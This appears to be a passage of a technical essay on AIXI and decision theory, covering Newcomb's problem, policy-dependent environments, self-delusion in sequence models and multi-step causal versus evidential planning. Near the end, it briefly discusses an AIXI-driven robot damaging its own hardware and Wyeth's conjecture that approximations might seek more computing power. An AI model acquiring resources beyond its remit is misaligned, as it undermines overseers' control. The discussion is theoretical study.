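| 1,000 | 1/999,001 | 19.9 |

This comparison is already part of AIXI's formula. If future rewards are discounted, N becomes the sum of the discount factors. An endless game in which each round counts 99 per cent as much as the one before has the same threshold as an undiscounted game of 100 rounds.

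AIXI tries one-boxing in the first round or never. Two-boxing leaves q unchanged, while the threshold rises as fewer rounds remain, so a trial that isn't worthwhile now won't be worthwhile later. If q starts below the threshold, AIXI earns a thousand dollars every round and never receives a percept indicating that a million was available. Leike's dogmatic weights rely on the same weakness, which is that AIXI doesn't test a belief when it expects the test to lose too much reward.

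The same reasoning can lead a one-boxing AIXI to experiment with two-boxing. It has found the box full every time, and the "always full" and "action-following" models predict this equally well. If the two models have equal weights, trying two-boxing once risks 999,000 dollars for the chance of an extra 1,000 in every remaining round, so the trial raises expected winnings when at least 1,000 rounds remain.

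All this assumes that the being foresees the agent's choice in each trial. A being that extrapolates from the agent's past choices would leave the box empty the first time the agent takes one box, and fill it in the next round. AIXI can represent this too, since past actions are inputs to its environments. Once it has learned the pattern, it gives up 1,000 dollars in one round to gain a million in the next. A causal decision theorist would do the same, because here the choice causes the later prediction.

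### How improbable are action-following programs?

Newcomb's original problem is a single choice, so AIXI would have to form its weights from other experience. Online commenters have disagreed about what AIXI would learn from that experience.

Some argue that a mature AIXI will have learned that the world follows something like physical laws. It might have watched the being play with a thousand other people, filling each box in advance and almost always predicting correctly, while AIXI's own box stood untouched in view. The programs that best describe these observations contain a predictor that studies the player, fills the box and leaves. In AIXI's own game, the same code determines the box's contents before it receives AIXI's action as input. An action-following program would need an extra clause to make the predictor use that input in this one game, which would add length without explaining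 anything AIXI has seen. AIXI therefore takes both boxes. The being can follow this argument without computing AIXI, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that the input tape already holds every action when the program starts running. A program may therefore use a later action to set up the early state of its simulated world, as long as no percept reveals this too soon. In a deterministic world, a different choice implies a different past, and a predictor who inspects the past will foresee the choice. On this view, an action-following program describes ordinary prediction. The extra code might take fewer than a hundred bits, and AIXI can collect a few hundred bits from a moment of video.

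The second side is right that an action-following program need not involve backward causation. At least three stories lead to the same probabilities ν(e‖a). The being may have read the agent's source code and predicted its choice, it may have cheated by filling the box after the choice, or the choice may have changed the past. AIXI's mixture distinguishes between these stories only if one has a shorter program. The chronological condition restricts only percepts, not hidden events, so a program can leave the box's content undetermined until the action arrives and fix it just before the agent opens the box. A rule against this would also exclude ordinary effects of actions, such as a lamp that comes on when the agent presses a switch.

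The claim about evidence is weaker, because information changes the relative weights of two programs only if they assigned it different probabilities. An action-following program and an "always empty" program can contain the same physics and predict a video equally well, in which case a gigabyte of video would not change their relative weights. Neither would the thousand games with other players, if both programs describe those games in the same way.

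Evidence from AIXI's own games can distinguish the action-following program from a rival, but only if AIXI's choices vary. Suppose the action-following program starts with a 100-bit disadvantage and the rival gives the opaque box an even chance of being full each round. Every round in which the content matches AIXI's choice then halves the rival's relative weight, and 91 such rounds take the action-following program past the threshold. A rival that predicted the content better would lose less weight per round. If AIXI takes one box only on days when the transparent box holds little, a program that fills the opaque box on those days predicts just as well without using the action. AIXI would have to break this pattern to tell the two programs apart.

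The dispute over length is harder to settle because the shortest description of the thousand games may not contain a mechanism. The bare rule "the content matches the choice" is very short, and it covers AIXI's own game without an extra clause. But it doesn't predict when the being will err, so the errors have to be encoded separately. Over a thousand games, this takes about 81 bits if the being is right 99 per cent of the time, and about 11 bits if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. A mechanism that predicted every error would save those bits but would itself take bits to specify. However, AIXI must also predict how the being talks and moves. A program that simulates the being in enough detail to do this may also predict its guesses about players with almost no extra code, in which case adding the bare rule would make the program longer.

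Some commenters have also suggested a program that assumes a particular prediction and runs for ever without output if the action contradicts it. In AIXI's formula, a program that stalls contributes no reward, so a "full" program that stalls on two-boxing gives one-boxing a million and two-boxing nothing. The extra condition might add only a few bits. But a version that stalls on one-boxing instead is about as short and favours two-boxing by slightly more, so this approach supports one-boxing only if something other than program length favours the first version.

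One commenter argued that AIXI must take one box by definition, because if it is convinced that it faces Newcomb's problem, most of its weight must lie on programs in which the box's content agrees with its next choice. However, the program "always empty" also meets this condition if AIXI takes both boxes. AIXI can be certain that the being has predicted it correctly and still compute that two-boxing pays 1,000 more, since it supplies both actions to the same program. The commenter treated the programs as generating actions along with percepts and divided by the probability of each action. That calculation is correct for a joint mixture, which AIXI does not use.

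Given the physics-based argument, an AIXI with long experience of a world where hidden objects stay put is more likely to take both boxes than one. The argument does not prove this, because the margin is only about ten bits, and changing the programming language can alter the difference in length between two programs by far more than that. The definition of AIXI does not specify the language, so it does not determine the choice in a single Newcomb problem.

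### Looking into the box

Action-following programs require that AIXI not see inside the opaque box before it chooses. If AIXI looks into the box at step 1 and chooses at step 2, the content is part of an earlier percept, so no program in the class can make what AIXI saw depend on the choice.

Once AIXI has seen whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more than taking one in every remaining program that leaves the content alone. AIXI therefore takes both, however much weight it gave before looking to programs in which the content follows the action. Not all of Everitt and colleagues' sequential rules lead to the same choice as AIXI in this version of the problem.

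The condition prevents an action from changing an earlier percept, but it still lets the action affect the money. A program may show a full box at step 1 and make the million vanish if the agent reaches for both boxes at step 2. AIXI would take one box if programs like this had more than a thousandth of the weight. The loss they describe is an ordinary, though strange, effect of the action, and experience with boxes gives such programs little support.

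### Environments that respond to the policy

A predictor may also respond to choices that the agent never gets to make. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing the million, so the contents depend on the agent's policy.

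No action-conditioned model can capture this game for all policies. Suppose two agents enter the room and see the boxes. The first would take one box on seeing the million, so it finds the million there. The second would take both on seeing the million, so it finds that box empty and never faces that choice. Both agents have performed the same action so far, entering the room. A function ν(e‖a) receives only that action, so it must give both agents the same probability of seeing the million and is wrong about at least one of them.

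For any single policy, some environment matches everything the agent observes. If AIXI follows the second agent's policy, "always empty" correctly predicts everything AIXI will ever see. But even perfect predictions under one policy may not show what a different policy would have earned.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes the restriction in terms of the agent's beliefs about its own choice. In AIXI's framework, the expected reward from an action X is the same however probable X was:

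$$E[R\mid X,\;P(X)=p]=E[R\mid X,\;P(X)=q]$$

Hoang contrasts this with a game of n closed boxes, one of which contains a prize. A being computes the probability the agent assigns to opening each box, and puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is at most 1/n. If there are two boxes and the agent is 70 per cent sure it will open the first, the prize is in the second. Whatever the agent believes, it must expect to miss the prize with probability at least 1 − 1/n. This result does not apply to AIXI because AIXI's environments cannot respond to such beliefs, which Hoang regards as a limitation of the framework. In the real world, another system might analyse an agent and exploit what it finds.

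Hoang also notes that AIXI's expected reward is a linear function of its policy. For a single choice, this means that a random mixture of actions earns the weighted average of what the actions earn separately, so it never beats the best of them. Games that respond to the policy can break this rule. In Gibbard and Harper's "Death in Damascus", a traveller must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts the traveller will be. Suppose that survival is worth 10 and that Death can foresee the traveller's probabilities but not the outcome of a random draw. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability p, and Death waits there with the same probability, the expected reward is

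$$p\cdot 10(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot 10p=20p(1-p)$$

Either city chosen for certain earns 0, while an even mixture earns 5. An action-conditioned model would average the two zeros.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes such games with a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the policy of some other part of the environment. If the function returns its input unchanged, that part behaves as a copy of the agent. A function that returns a distorted version of the agent's policy represents a less accurate predictor.

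### Learning in Newcomblike environments

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what ordinary learning algorithms do in such games. Its practical example is a self-driving car whose manufacturer compares careful and aggressive driving by having the car pick a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. But once people know that a whole fleet drives carefully, they start cutting in front of it. The experiment misses this because it measures only the effect of the day's action, not the effect of the policy.

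Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the rewards and the next state can also depend directly on the policy. Their version of Newcomb's problem has prizes of 5 and 10. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

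$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of p, yet the best policy is to take one box every time.

These algorithms estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. If some other action did better under the final policy, an agent with accurate estimates would move away from that policy. In their Newcomb game, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. The proof requires the agent to keep exploring. An agent that stops trying two-boxing can settle on one-boxing, because it no longer compares the two.

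In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the even mixture. An agent that takes the best-looking action except for occasional random trials cannot adopt it, so its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues had more success with agents that choose better-looking actions more often and reduce their randomness slowly. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, simulations of such agents reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time. But they also constructed a game in which agents of this type fail to converge.

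These theorems do not apply directly to AIXI, which weighs whole environments and has no built-in random trials. In Newcomb's problem, this difference can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent takes one box in a random 5 per cent of rounds. The predictor knows this rate but not which rounds they will be, so it fills the opaque box 5 per cent of the time, whichever action the agent draws. The agent soon sees mismatches, such as an empty box when it takes only one, and correctly concludes that the content does not depend on its action. It would therefore learn to take both boxes. If AIXI breaks any ties by a fixed rule, its history determines its choices, so a perfect predictor can foresee them all. AIXI then finds the opaque box full whenever it takes one box and empty whenever it takes both, and could learn to take one.

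Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can model this case. AIXI's action-following programs describe the same case, so they are adequate for the classic problem but fail for the transparent version.

An agent can avoid the trouble with ratifiable policies by assigning values to policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does this. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice for agents that cannot assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about. The agent considers a set of possible models and picks the policy with the highest worst-case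 expected reward across them.

In their Newcomb game, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. A predictor of accuracy α reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected reward of the policy is therefore

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,]+(1-p)=p\,(20\alpha-11)+11-10\alpha$$

This increases with p when α is above 0.55. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent correctly took one box above that accuracy and two boxes below it. They report that the same method finds the best policies in Death in Damascus.

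The worst-case rule seems to have little effect on the Newcomb result, since the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. An evidential agent would also switch to one-boxing at 0.55, so the game does not distinguish between the two approaches. Aryal and colleagues' agent also learns nothing about the predictor. It starts with a correct account of how the prediction depends on its policy, whereas Bell and colleagues' learners had to discover from their rewards how the game worked.

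## Should an agent treat its own choice as an intervention?

Choosing an action never changes AIXI's beliefs about the opaque box, because its environment models assign no probabilities to actions. One argument for this approach is that an agent has no use for such probabilities while it is deciding. Another is that a system that treats its own outputs as evidence will draw false conclusions from them. Evidential decision theorists reply that a choice can carry real information about the world, and that an agent should use it.

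### Probabilities for one's own options

A diner who prefers red wine is choosing between red and white. The waiter may think she is 70 per cent likely to order red. According to the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction", the diner herself should not assign a probability to her choice while she is making it. Levi (2007) defends this thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* with an argument about bets.

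1. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option that the agent could have taken.
2. If the diner has a probability for ordering red, it equals the fair price of a bet that pays her one dollar if she orders red.
3. She controls the outcome, so she can accept the bet and then order red. She gains at any price below a dollar, which makes the fair price a dollar and the probability 1.
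4. She is now certain that she will order red, and an agent cannot regard an option as open if she is certain that she won't take it.
5. Red is therefore her only option, and her principles have nothing to rule out. The same would hold for every decision, which contradicts the first premise.

Levi concludes that she should not assign a probability to her choosing either wine. He does not claim that doing so is incoherent in itself, but she could not use the probabilities to set betting prices or calculate expected utilities, and he sees no other use for them in deliberation.

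Critics mostly attack the link between probabilities and bets. The philosopher James Joyce, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that betting on one's own act may change the probability the bet is supposed to measure, just as a thermometer may change the temperature of a liquid. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally confident that he will, but the bet would keep him awake.

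Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that someone willing to accept a bet together with an act may not be willing to accept the bet on its own. Levi answers that someone who considers the bet on its own has stopped treating the act as hers to choose, but he grants that the price she would pay while deliberating doesn't reveal a degree of belief. They therefore agree that the bet is a bad measure of belief, but disagree about whether a probability that bets cannot measure is worth having.

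Hájek also denies that an agent who is certain she will choose rationally must be certain what she will choose. The diner may be sure that she will pick the better wine and still need time to work out which it is. Even after she has settled on red, she can still order white.

Wolfgang Spohn had given a simpler argument in 1977. An agent picks the act she likes most, however probable that act is, so probabilities for acts do no work in a decision model and should be left out. Hájek replies that even causal decision theory may need them. When acts correlate with hidden states, the probability of a hidden state depends on the probability of the act. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent will take one box with probability q, then

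$$P(\text{full})=0.99q+0.01(1-q)$$

This makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where CDT prefers two boxes at every value of P(full), but it does in Death in Damascus. If the traveller stays with probability q and Death's predictions are also 99% reliable, Death waits in Damascus with probability 0.01 + 0.98q. CDT then recommends leaving when q is above a half and staying when it is below. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as the agent repeatedly revising q in response to such calculations. On his account, deliberation consists largely of the agent's predictions of its own choice, which Levi and Spohn would exclude.

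The thesis also seems to make probabilities appear and disappear for no reason. In the afternoon the diner may have a probability for ordering red, lose it when she opens the menu and regain it when she has decided, although Bayes' rule describes neither change. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that any real reasoner has gaps like this. A detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no settled probability while she works through new evidence. Liu and Price add that much of the dispute is about what to call a credence, since one could also say that the detective keeps her old probability with a warning attached.

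In Everitt and colleagues' model of Newcomb's problem, the even odds and 1 per cent error rate already imply that the agent will take one box with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Levi denies that a problem described this way is a proper decision problem, because he accepts only theories that give the probability of each consequence for each option and assign no probability to the options themselves.

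An AIXI environment model is a family of probability distributions, one for each course of action, instead of a single joint distribution. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) describes the same structure. Such a model has no probabilities for actions, so it cannot represent their causes, and every action in it is uncaused.

However, leaving out these probabilities does not settle whether to take one box or two, because the family could contain either evidential or causal probabilities. Levi notes that the theories he accepts can give acts the same expected utilities as Jeffrey's theory does. Spohn gets causal values because he also requires the family to come from deleting the factors for actions in a causal model. Hutter's definition of AIXI does not include this requirement.

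### Sequence models that believe their own outputs

In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, including Hutter and Everitt, arrive at interventions from a practical problem. A sequence model is trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. If such a model has learned from records of an expert at work, it might seem able to do the expert's job by repeatedly making the move it predicts the expert would make.

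Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the model learns by watching. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

Now suppose the model chooses without information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2. But the box it picks contains the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

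Their remedy is to condition on observations and intervene on the model's own actions. Write θ for the hidden location, a for the action and o for what the model finds. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice, so before opening the box, the model still gives the prize a probability of one half. Over many steps, the model draws each new action from its prediction of what the expert would do, conditioning on its observations and treating all its own past actions as interventions.

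Ortega and colleagues tested both rules on a row of five slot machines. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert in the model plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model played three runs of twenty rounds under each rule, without knowing which machine was best. When it conditioned on its own choices, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs it settled mainly on a wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

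The table shows why by giving the effect of one play on the odds that the best machine is the chosen one rather than a particular other one.

| Result | Conditioning on the choice | Intervening on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 6 × 3 = 18 times higher | 3 times higher |
| No payout | 6 × 1/3 = 2 times higher | 3 times lower |

The factor of 6 is 0.6/0.1, the evidence that an expert's choice would have provided. It outweighs the evidence from a failure, so a model that conditions on its own choices becomes more confident in a machine after every play, even when the machine pays nothing.

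In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's earlier words are actions. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model that treats both the same way will take its own mistakes as evidence about the situation. Training new models on text from earlier ones would reinforce these errors. They also warn against conditioning a model's predictions on a high final reward, because the agent chooses that goal itself, and conditioning on its own choice can give it false information about the task.

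A model can learn the interventional rule if an expert is available during training. The model makes its own move, the expert shows what they would have done at that point, and training penalises the model for giving the expert's move a low probability. Recordings alone are not enough in general. Once the model makes a move that the expert did not, the recording no longer shows what would have followed, and a different recording may come from a task with a different hidden state. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2021. They expect little harm where observations reveal the hidden state, since the two rules then make nearly the same predictions.

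Reinforcement learning avoids the delusion without a do-operator because it uses actions only to select a probability distribution. AIXI treats actions the same way when it updates its weights. If AIXI picked box 1, it would still assign a probability of one half to the prize being there until it looked inside.

An evidential decision theorist would not make the mistake with the boxes either. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice does not. A correct joint distribution would therefore treat the model's choice as independent of the prize, and conditioning on that choice would leave the probability at one half. The delusion comes from applying the expert's P(a | θ) to an agent that lacks the expert's knowledge. In Newcomb's problem, the being has examined the agent itself, so the correlation between the agent's choice and the being's prediction is real.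 The correlation is also real for the two robots that run the same software, where learning from the choice gave the better forecast. A rule against learning from one's own actions therefore prevents an error in the prize and frog examples but causes one in the robot example.

### What a choice reveals

The general argument for evidential choice starts from the robots' situation. An agent's choice results from facts about the agent, such as its software or character, and other things it cares about may depend on the same facts. If so, the choice is evidence about those things, and a rational agent uses all its evidence.

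Causal decision theorists can accept that the choice is evidence, but they deny that this evidence gives the agent a reason to act, because a good decision aims to produce a good outcome and not merely a sign of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them, Christopher Hitchcock, also holds that a deliberating agent should pretend that nothing causally influences its act. AIXI does not need to pretend, because its models cannot represent such an influence.

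One-boxers also point to the results, since they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They may even advise an agent to cultivate, before the being makes its prediction, a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box later is irrational.

Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976 but came to see the complaint about rewards for irrationality as "self-pitying". He now argues for taking one box in causal terms, by separating the decision from the act. If the agent made its decision early enough for the being to detect it, the decision caused both the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box helps cause the box to be filled. He compares this to smoking, where quitting does no good if a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, but a rational person would try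 not to have the desire if the desire itself causes cancer.

Spohn's argument requires the agent to have been committed to taking one box before it heard of the problem. He admits that this is the weak part, and suggests that people often discover through reflection that they had already decided. AIXI's formula compares actions at the moment of acting, so it doesn't account for an earlier decision of this kind.

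Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, argues that CDT also fails in deterministic worlds, even without a predictor. In one example, which involves a bet on the distant past, an agent must take one of two bets today. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world a thousand years ago determined that the agent would take bet B today.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Win 10 | Lose 1 |
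| Bet B | Win 1 | Lose 10 |

Bet A is better by 9 in both columns, and nobody can affect the world of a thousand years ago, so CDT recommends A. But an agent who is sure that the world is deterministic knows that anyone who takes A will lose 1 and anyone who takes B will win 1, so EDT recommends B.

As in Newcomb's problem, AIXI's choice depends on the weights it gives to different programs. A is better by 9 under programs that fix the truth of P regardless of the action, and B is better by 2 under programs that make P true exactly when the action is B. AIXI therefore takes B only if the second kind has more than 9/11 of the weight. In Newcomb's problem, a thousandth of the weight was enough because the opaque box held so much more than the transparent one.

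Causal decision theorists disagree about how to respond to determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several have amended the theory, including Adam Elga and Boris Kment, while others, including Joyce, defend it as it stands. The encyclopedia also includes the objection that Ahmed's wider case relies on a disputed principle for judging sequences of choices. On the common view, an agent directly controls only its present choice, and a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational.

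Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to reconcile the two theories by explaining causation from an agent's point of view. He begins with David Lewis's rule that someone who knows a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads should normally be 50 per cent confident that it will. Lewis allowed an exception for people with direct information about the outcome, for instance from a reliable crystal ball.

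Suppose a bet on heads would pay 100 and a bet on tails 50. The coin is fair, but a trustworthy crystal ball shows that people who bet on either side nearly always see it land tails. Given the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth 50 and a bet on tails 25. If the probability of tails is instead 0.99, a bet on heads is worth 1 and a bet on tails 49.5. Lewis's exception supports the second calculation. If the crystal ball's information depends on which bet the person makes, the case resembles Newcomb's problem, which Price regards as a special case of the same kind of evidence. He argues that in some such cases Lewis's exception amounts to the advice of evidential decision theory, although Lewis himself took both boxes.

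Price proposes that part of what causation means is that beliefs about causes guide the conditional probabilities an agent uses in deciding. If a choice in Newcomb's problem really did give the deciding agent evidence about the box's contents, it would count as a cause of those contents, and both evidential and causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. He applies this only to the most supernatural versions of the problem. In realistic cases, he thinks evidential theorists should follow the causal recommendation.

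Price anticipates the obvious objection that he has merely changed the meaning of a word. Gallow replies in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing the outcome in advance poses no new threat to CDT, which would leave Price's proposal with less to repair. Hájek disputes Price's earlier, related claim that an agent who is still deciding has no evidence about what it will choose. The agent can remember its past choices, and it may notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see.

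For AIXI, much of this dispute is about how to describe its models, because an action-following program need not specify why the contents match the choice. If such programs came to dominate the mixture, AIXI would take one box whether we follow Price's account, which allows us to say that the choice affects the box, or Lewis's, which does not.

### When something alters the action

The separation between AIXI and its environment also causes difficulty outside Newcomb's problem. AIXI's definition specifies what it does only after histories that its own choices could have produced. If a fault or an engineer changes an action before it reaches the environment, the definition must be extended to specify what AIXI does next.

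The simplest extension takes the recorded actions as given and plans as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares it to taking over a video game from a friend who has been playing badly. The friend's choice of buttons is not evidence about the rules of the game. But if the altered actions came from interference with AIXI's own hardware, AIXI would not learn that its actions depend on that hardware. Critics have therefore suggested that a robot controlled by AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happened. Hutter has maintained that it would not, since people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine.

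Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions. It works out from the percepts alone what AIXI would have done at each step, and uses those choices as its history. If π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the reconstructed actions are

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Suppose engineers stimulate the robot's circuits, and the robot goes right although AIXI chose left, so its camera shows the right-hand corridor. One hypothesis is that the motors obey 99 per cent of commands, and another is that the stimulation reverses half of them. The simple extension gives both hypotheses "right" as the action, so the camera image counts against interference by about two to one. The variant gives them "left", so the same image favours interference by fifty to one.

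Wyeth's theorem makes this precise. Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each actual action a′, given the intended action and the history. Let μ_f be an environment that receives the intended action, alters it according to f and passes the result to the original environment μ. Then for every sequence of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'}P(a',e\mid\text{variant altered by }f\text{, in }\mu)=P(e\mid\text{AIXI, in }\mu_f)$$

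In the proof, the variant's intended actions depend only on the percepts, so they are a* however f altered the earlier actions. The probability of the actual actions and percepts is therefore the product of f's probabilities for the actions, given the intentions a*, and μ's probabilities for the percepts. Summing over all possible actual actions gives μ_f(e‖a*), by the definition of μ_f. The two agents also have the same expected reward.

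For the variant, interference is thus part of the environment μ_f, which is in AIXI's class whenever μ and f are computable. Wyeth infers that after some harmless experiments on its hardware, the variant would expect an anvil to do permanent damage. This inference is informal, because it requires the experiments to make environments with such damage probable enough. The theorem shows only that the variant would do as well as AIXI does in μ_f, not that AIXI would learn μ_f in time.

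The theorem also covers only changes to the action after AIXI has chosen it. In Newcomb's problem, nothing alters the action, so μ_f equals μ and the variant chooses exactly as AIXI does. The variant can discover that its outputs are unreliable, but it still cannot represent its choices as the product of hidden facts about itself.

A real machine would have to reconstruct its past choices with an approximation of AIXI, and the theorem does not cover approximations. After an upgrade, it might reconstruct better choices than the ones it made, and conclude that something had interfered with its earlier actions. Wyeth suggests that some approximations might then seek more computing power to reduce the apparent interference, but has not been able to prove this.

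## Causal and evidential decision theory over many steps

The one-shot formulas for CDT and EDT specify whether an agent treats its single action as evidence. They do not specify whether an agent that acts over many steps should also treat its past actions and its plan for later ones as evidence. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend EDT to many steps and only one for CDT.

### A model that predicts the agent's own actions

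Everitt and colleagues call their model physicalistic because the environment contains the agent. In such a model, an action can be both a means to an end and a symptom of some condition. In their example, looking at cat pictures may be a way to put off work and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

The model begins with a hidden state s, which holds information about the agent that the agent cannot access. This state may influence every action and every percept, and each action and percept may influence everything that comes after it. If hᵢ is the history before step i, the agent's model μ gives a hidden state and a history of t − 1 steps the probability

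$$\mu(s,\,a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1})=\mu(s)\prod_{i=1}^{t-1}\mu(a_i\mid s,h_i)\,\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i a_i)$$

Here μ(s) is the agent's initial belief about the hidden state, μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) is its forecast of its own action, and μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ) is its forecast of the percept that follows. Any joint distribution can be factored this way, so the equation alone doesn't rule any out. The do-operator also requires each factor to describe what causes its variable.

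AIXI has to find a good model among all the computable ones, but this agent is given μ. The paper supplies the model so that it can study problems that come from planning without adding those caused by a poor model. It does not assume that μ generates the actual history. The agent's policy π is deterministic while μ leaves the agent's actions uncertain, so the model and the agent never quite match. The environment may also modify the agent's program, in which case the agent may not do what it planned. The paper assumes only that μ is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent.

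### Planning for a fixed lifetime

The agent gets a utility u(eₜ) from each percept and cares about the total up to a fixed step m, called its lifetime. Fixing the end point keeps the total finite and helps the agent keep to its plans. For example, if a savings jar gains a dollar every day until someone opens it, an agent that always counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards will plan each day to open the jar the next day. This agent is time-inconsistent because it drops its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. An agent with a fixed lifetime plans to open the jar on its last day and follows that plan.

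To state this exactly, let V^π(h aₜ) be the total utility that the agent expects from step t to step m if it takes aₜ after the history h and follows π from then on. The policy is optimal and time-consistent if

$$\pi(h)=\arg\max_{a}V^{\pi}(h\,a)$$

for every history h that ends before the agent's lifetime does. The condition covers histories that would arise only if the agent departed from its plan. Working backwards from step m produces such a policy, because the value of an action depends only on what the agent would do afterwards.

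### Actions the agent is certain not to take

EDT needs the probability P(e | a) for each available action, which is P(e, a) divided by P(a). If the agent is certain that it will not take a, P(e, a) and P(a) are both zero and the ratio is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) show in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this can easily happen. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has a sufficiently accurate description of it, including the agent itself, then every action except one has probability zero, so the agent cannot evaluate any alternative to the one it will take.

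Everitt and colleagues exclude this case with a condition called action positivity. For every hidden state s, history h and action a,

$$\mu(h\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\mu(a\mid s,h)>0$$

Since the condition applies within each hidden state, no action by itself can rule out a hidden state. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must therefore have a nonzero chance of error. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption, called a grain of uncertainty, but apply it to the agent's whole mixture of joint models. Individual joint models may then exclude some actions, as long as the mixture gives every history a positive probability. Including one joint model in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

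Even when every action has positive probability, the calculation can give bad results. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, uses a similar example to show how such a belief can sustain itself. An agent always takes the left path because going right would be a sign of damaged circuits. Because it never goes right, it never learns what an undamaged agent would find there.

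Forcing the agent to try each action at unpredictable moments would give it real data. But *Embedded Agency* points out that an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. For example, an interviewer who can read a security guard's source code might overlook one random theft but would never hire a guard who steals as a rule. The agents of Everitt and colleagues do not experiment this way, because their uncertainty about their actions exists only in the model.

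CDT handles the cosmic ray better. Intervening on the action removes the factor μ(a | s, h), so the probability of damage stays as low as it was before the agent considered going right. Over many steps, though, CDT also needs past actions to have positive probability if it treats them as evidence, because updating on an action means dividing by its probability.

### Three ways to predict the next percept

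The three rules of Everitt and colleagues share one recursion:

$$V^{\pi}(h\,a_t)=\sum_{e_t}q(e_t)\,\big[\,u(e_t)+V^{\pi}(h\,a_te_t)\,\big]$$

The sum runs over the possible next percepts. For each one, q(eₜ) is its probability, u(eₜ) is its utility, and V^π(h aₜeₜ) is the value of continuing with whatever action π prescribes next. The value of continuing is zero once step m has passed. The rules differ only in how they define q:

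$$\text{SCDT:}\quad q(e_t)=\mu(e_t\mid h,\,do(a_t))$$

$$\text{SAEDT:}\quad q(e_t)=\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

$$\text{SPEDT:}\quad q(e_t)=\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t,\,\pi_{t+1:m})$$

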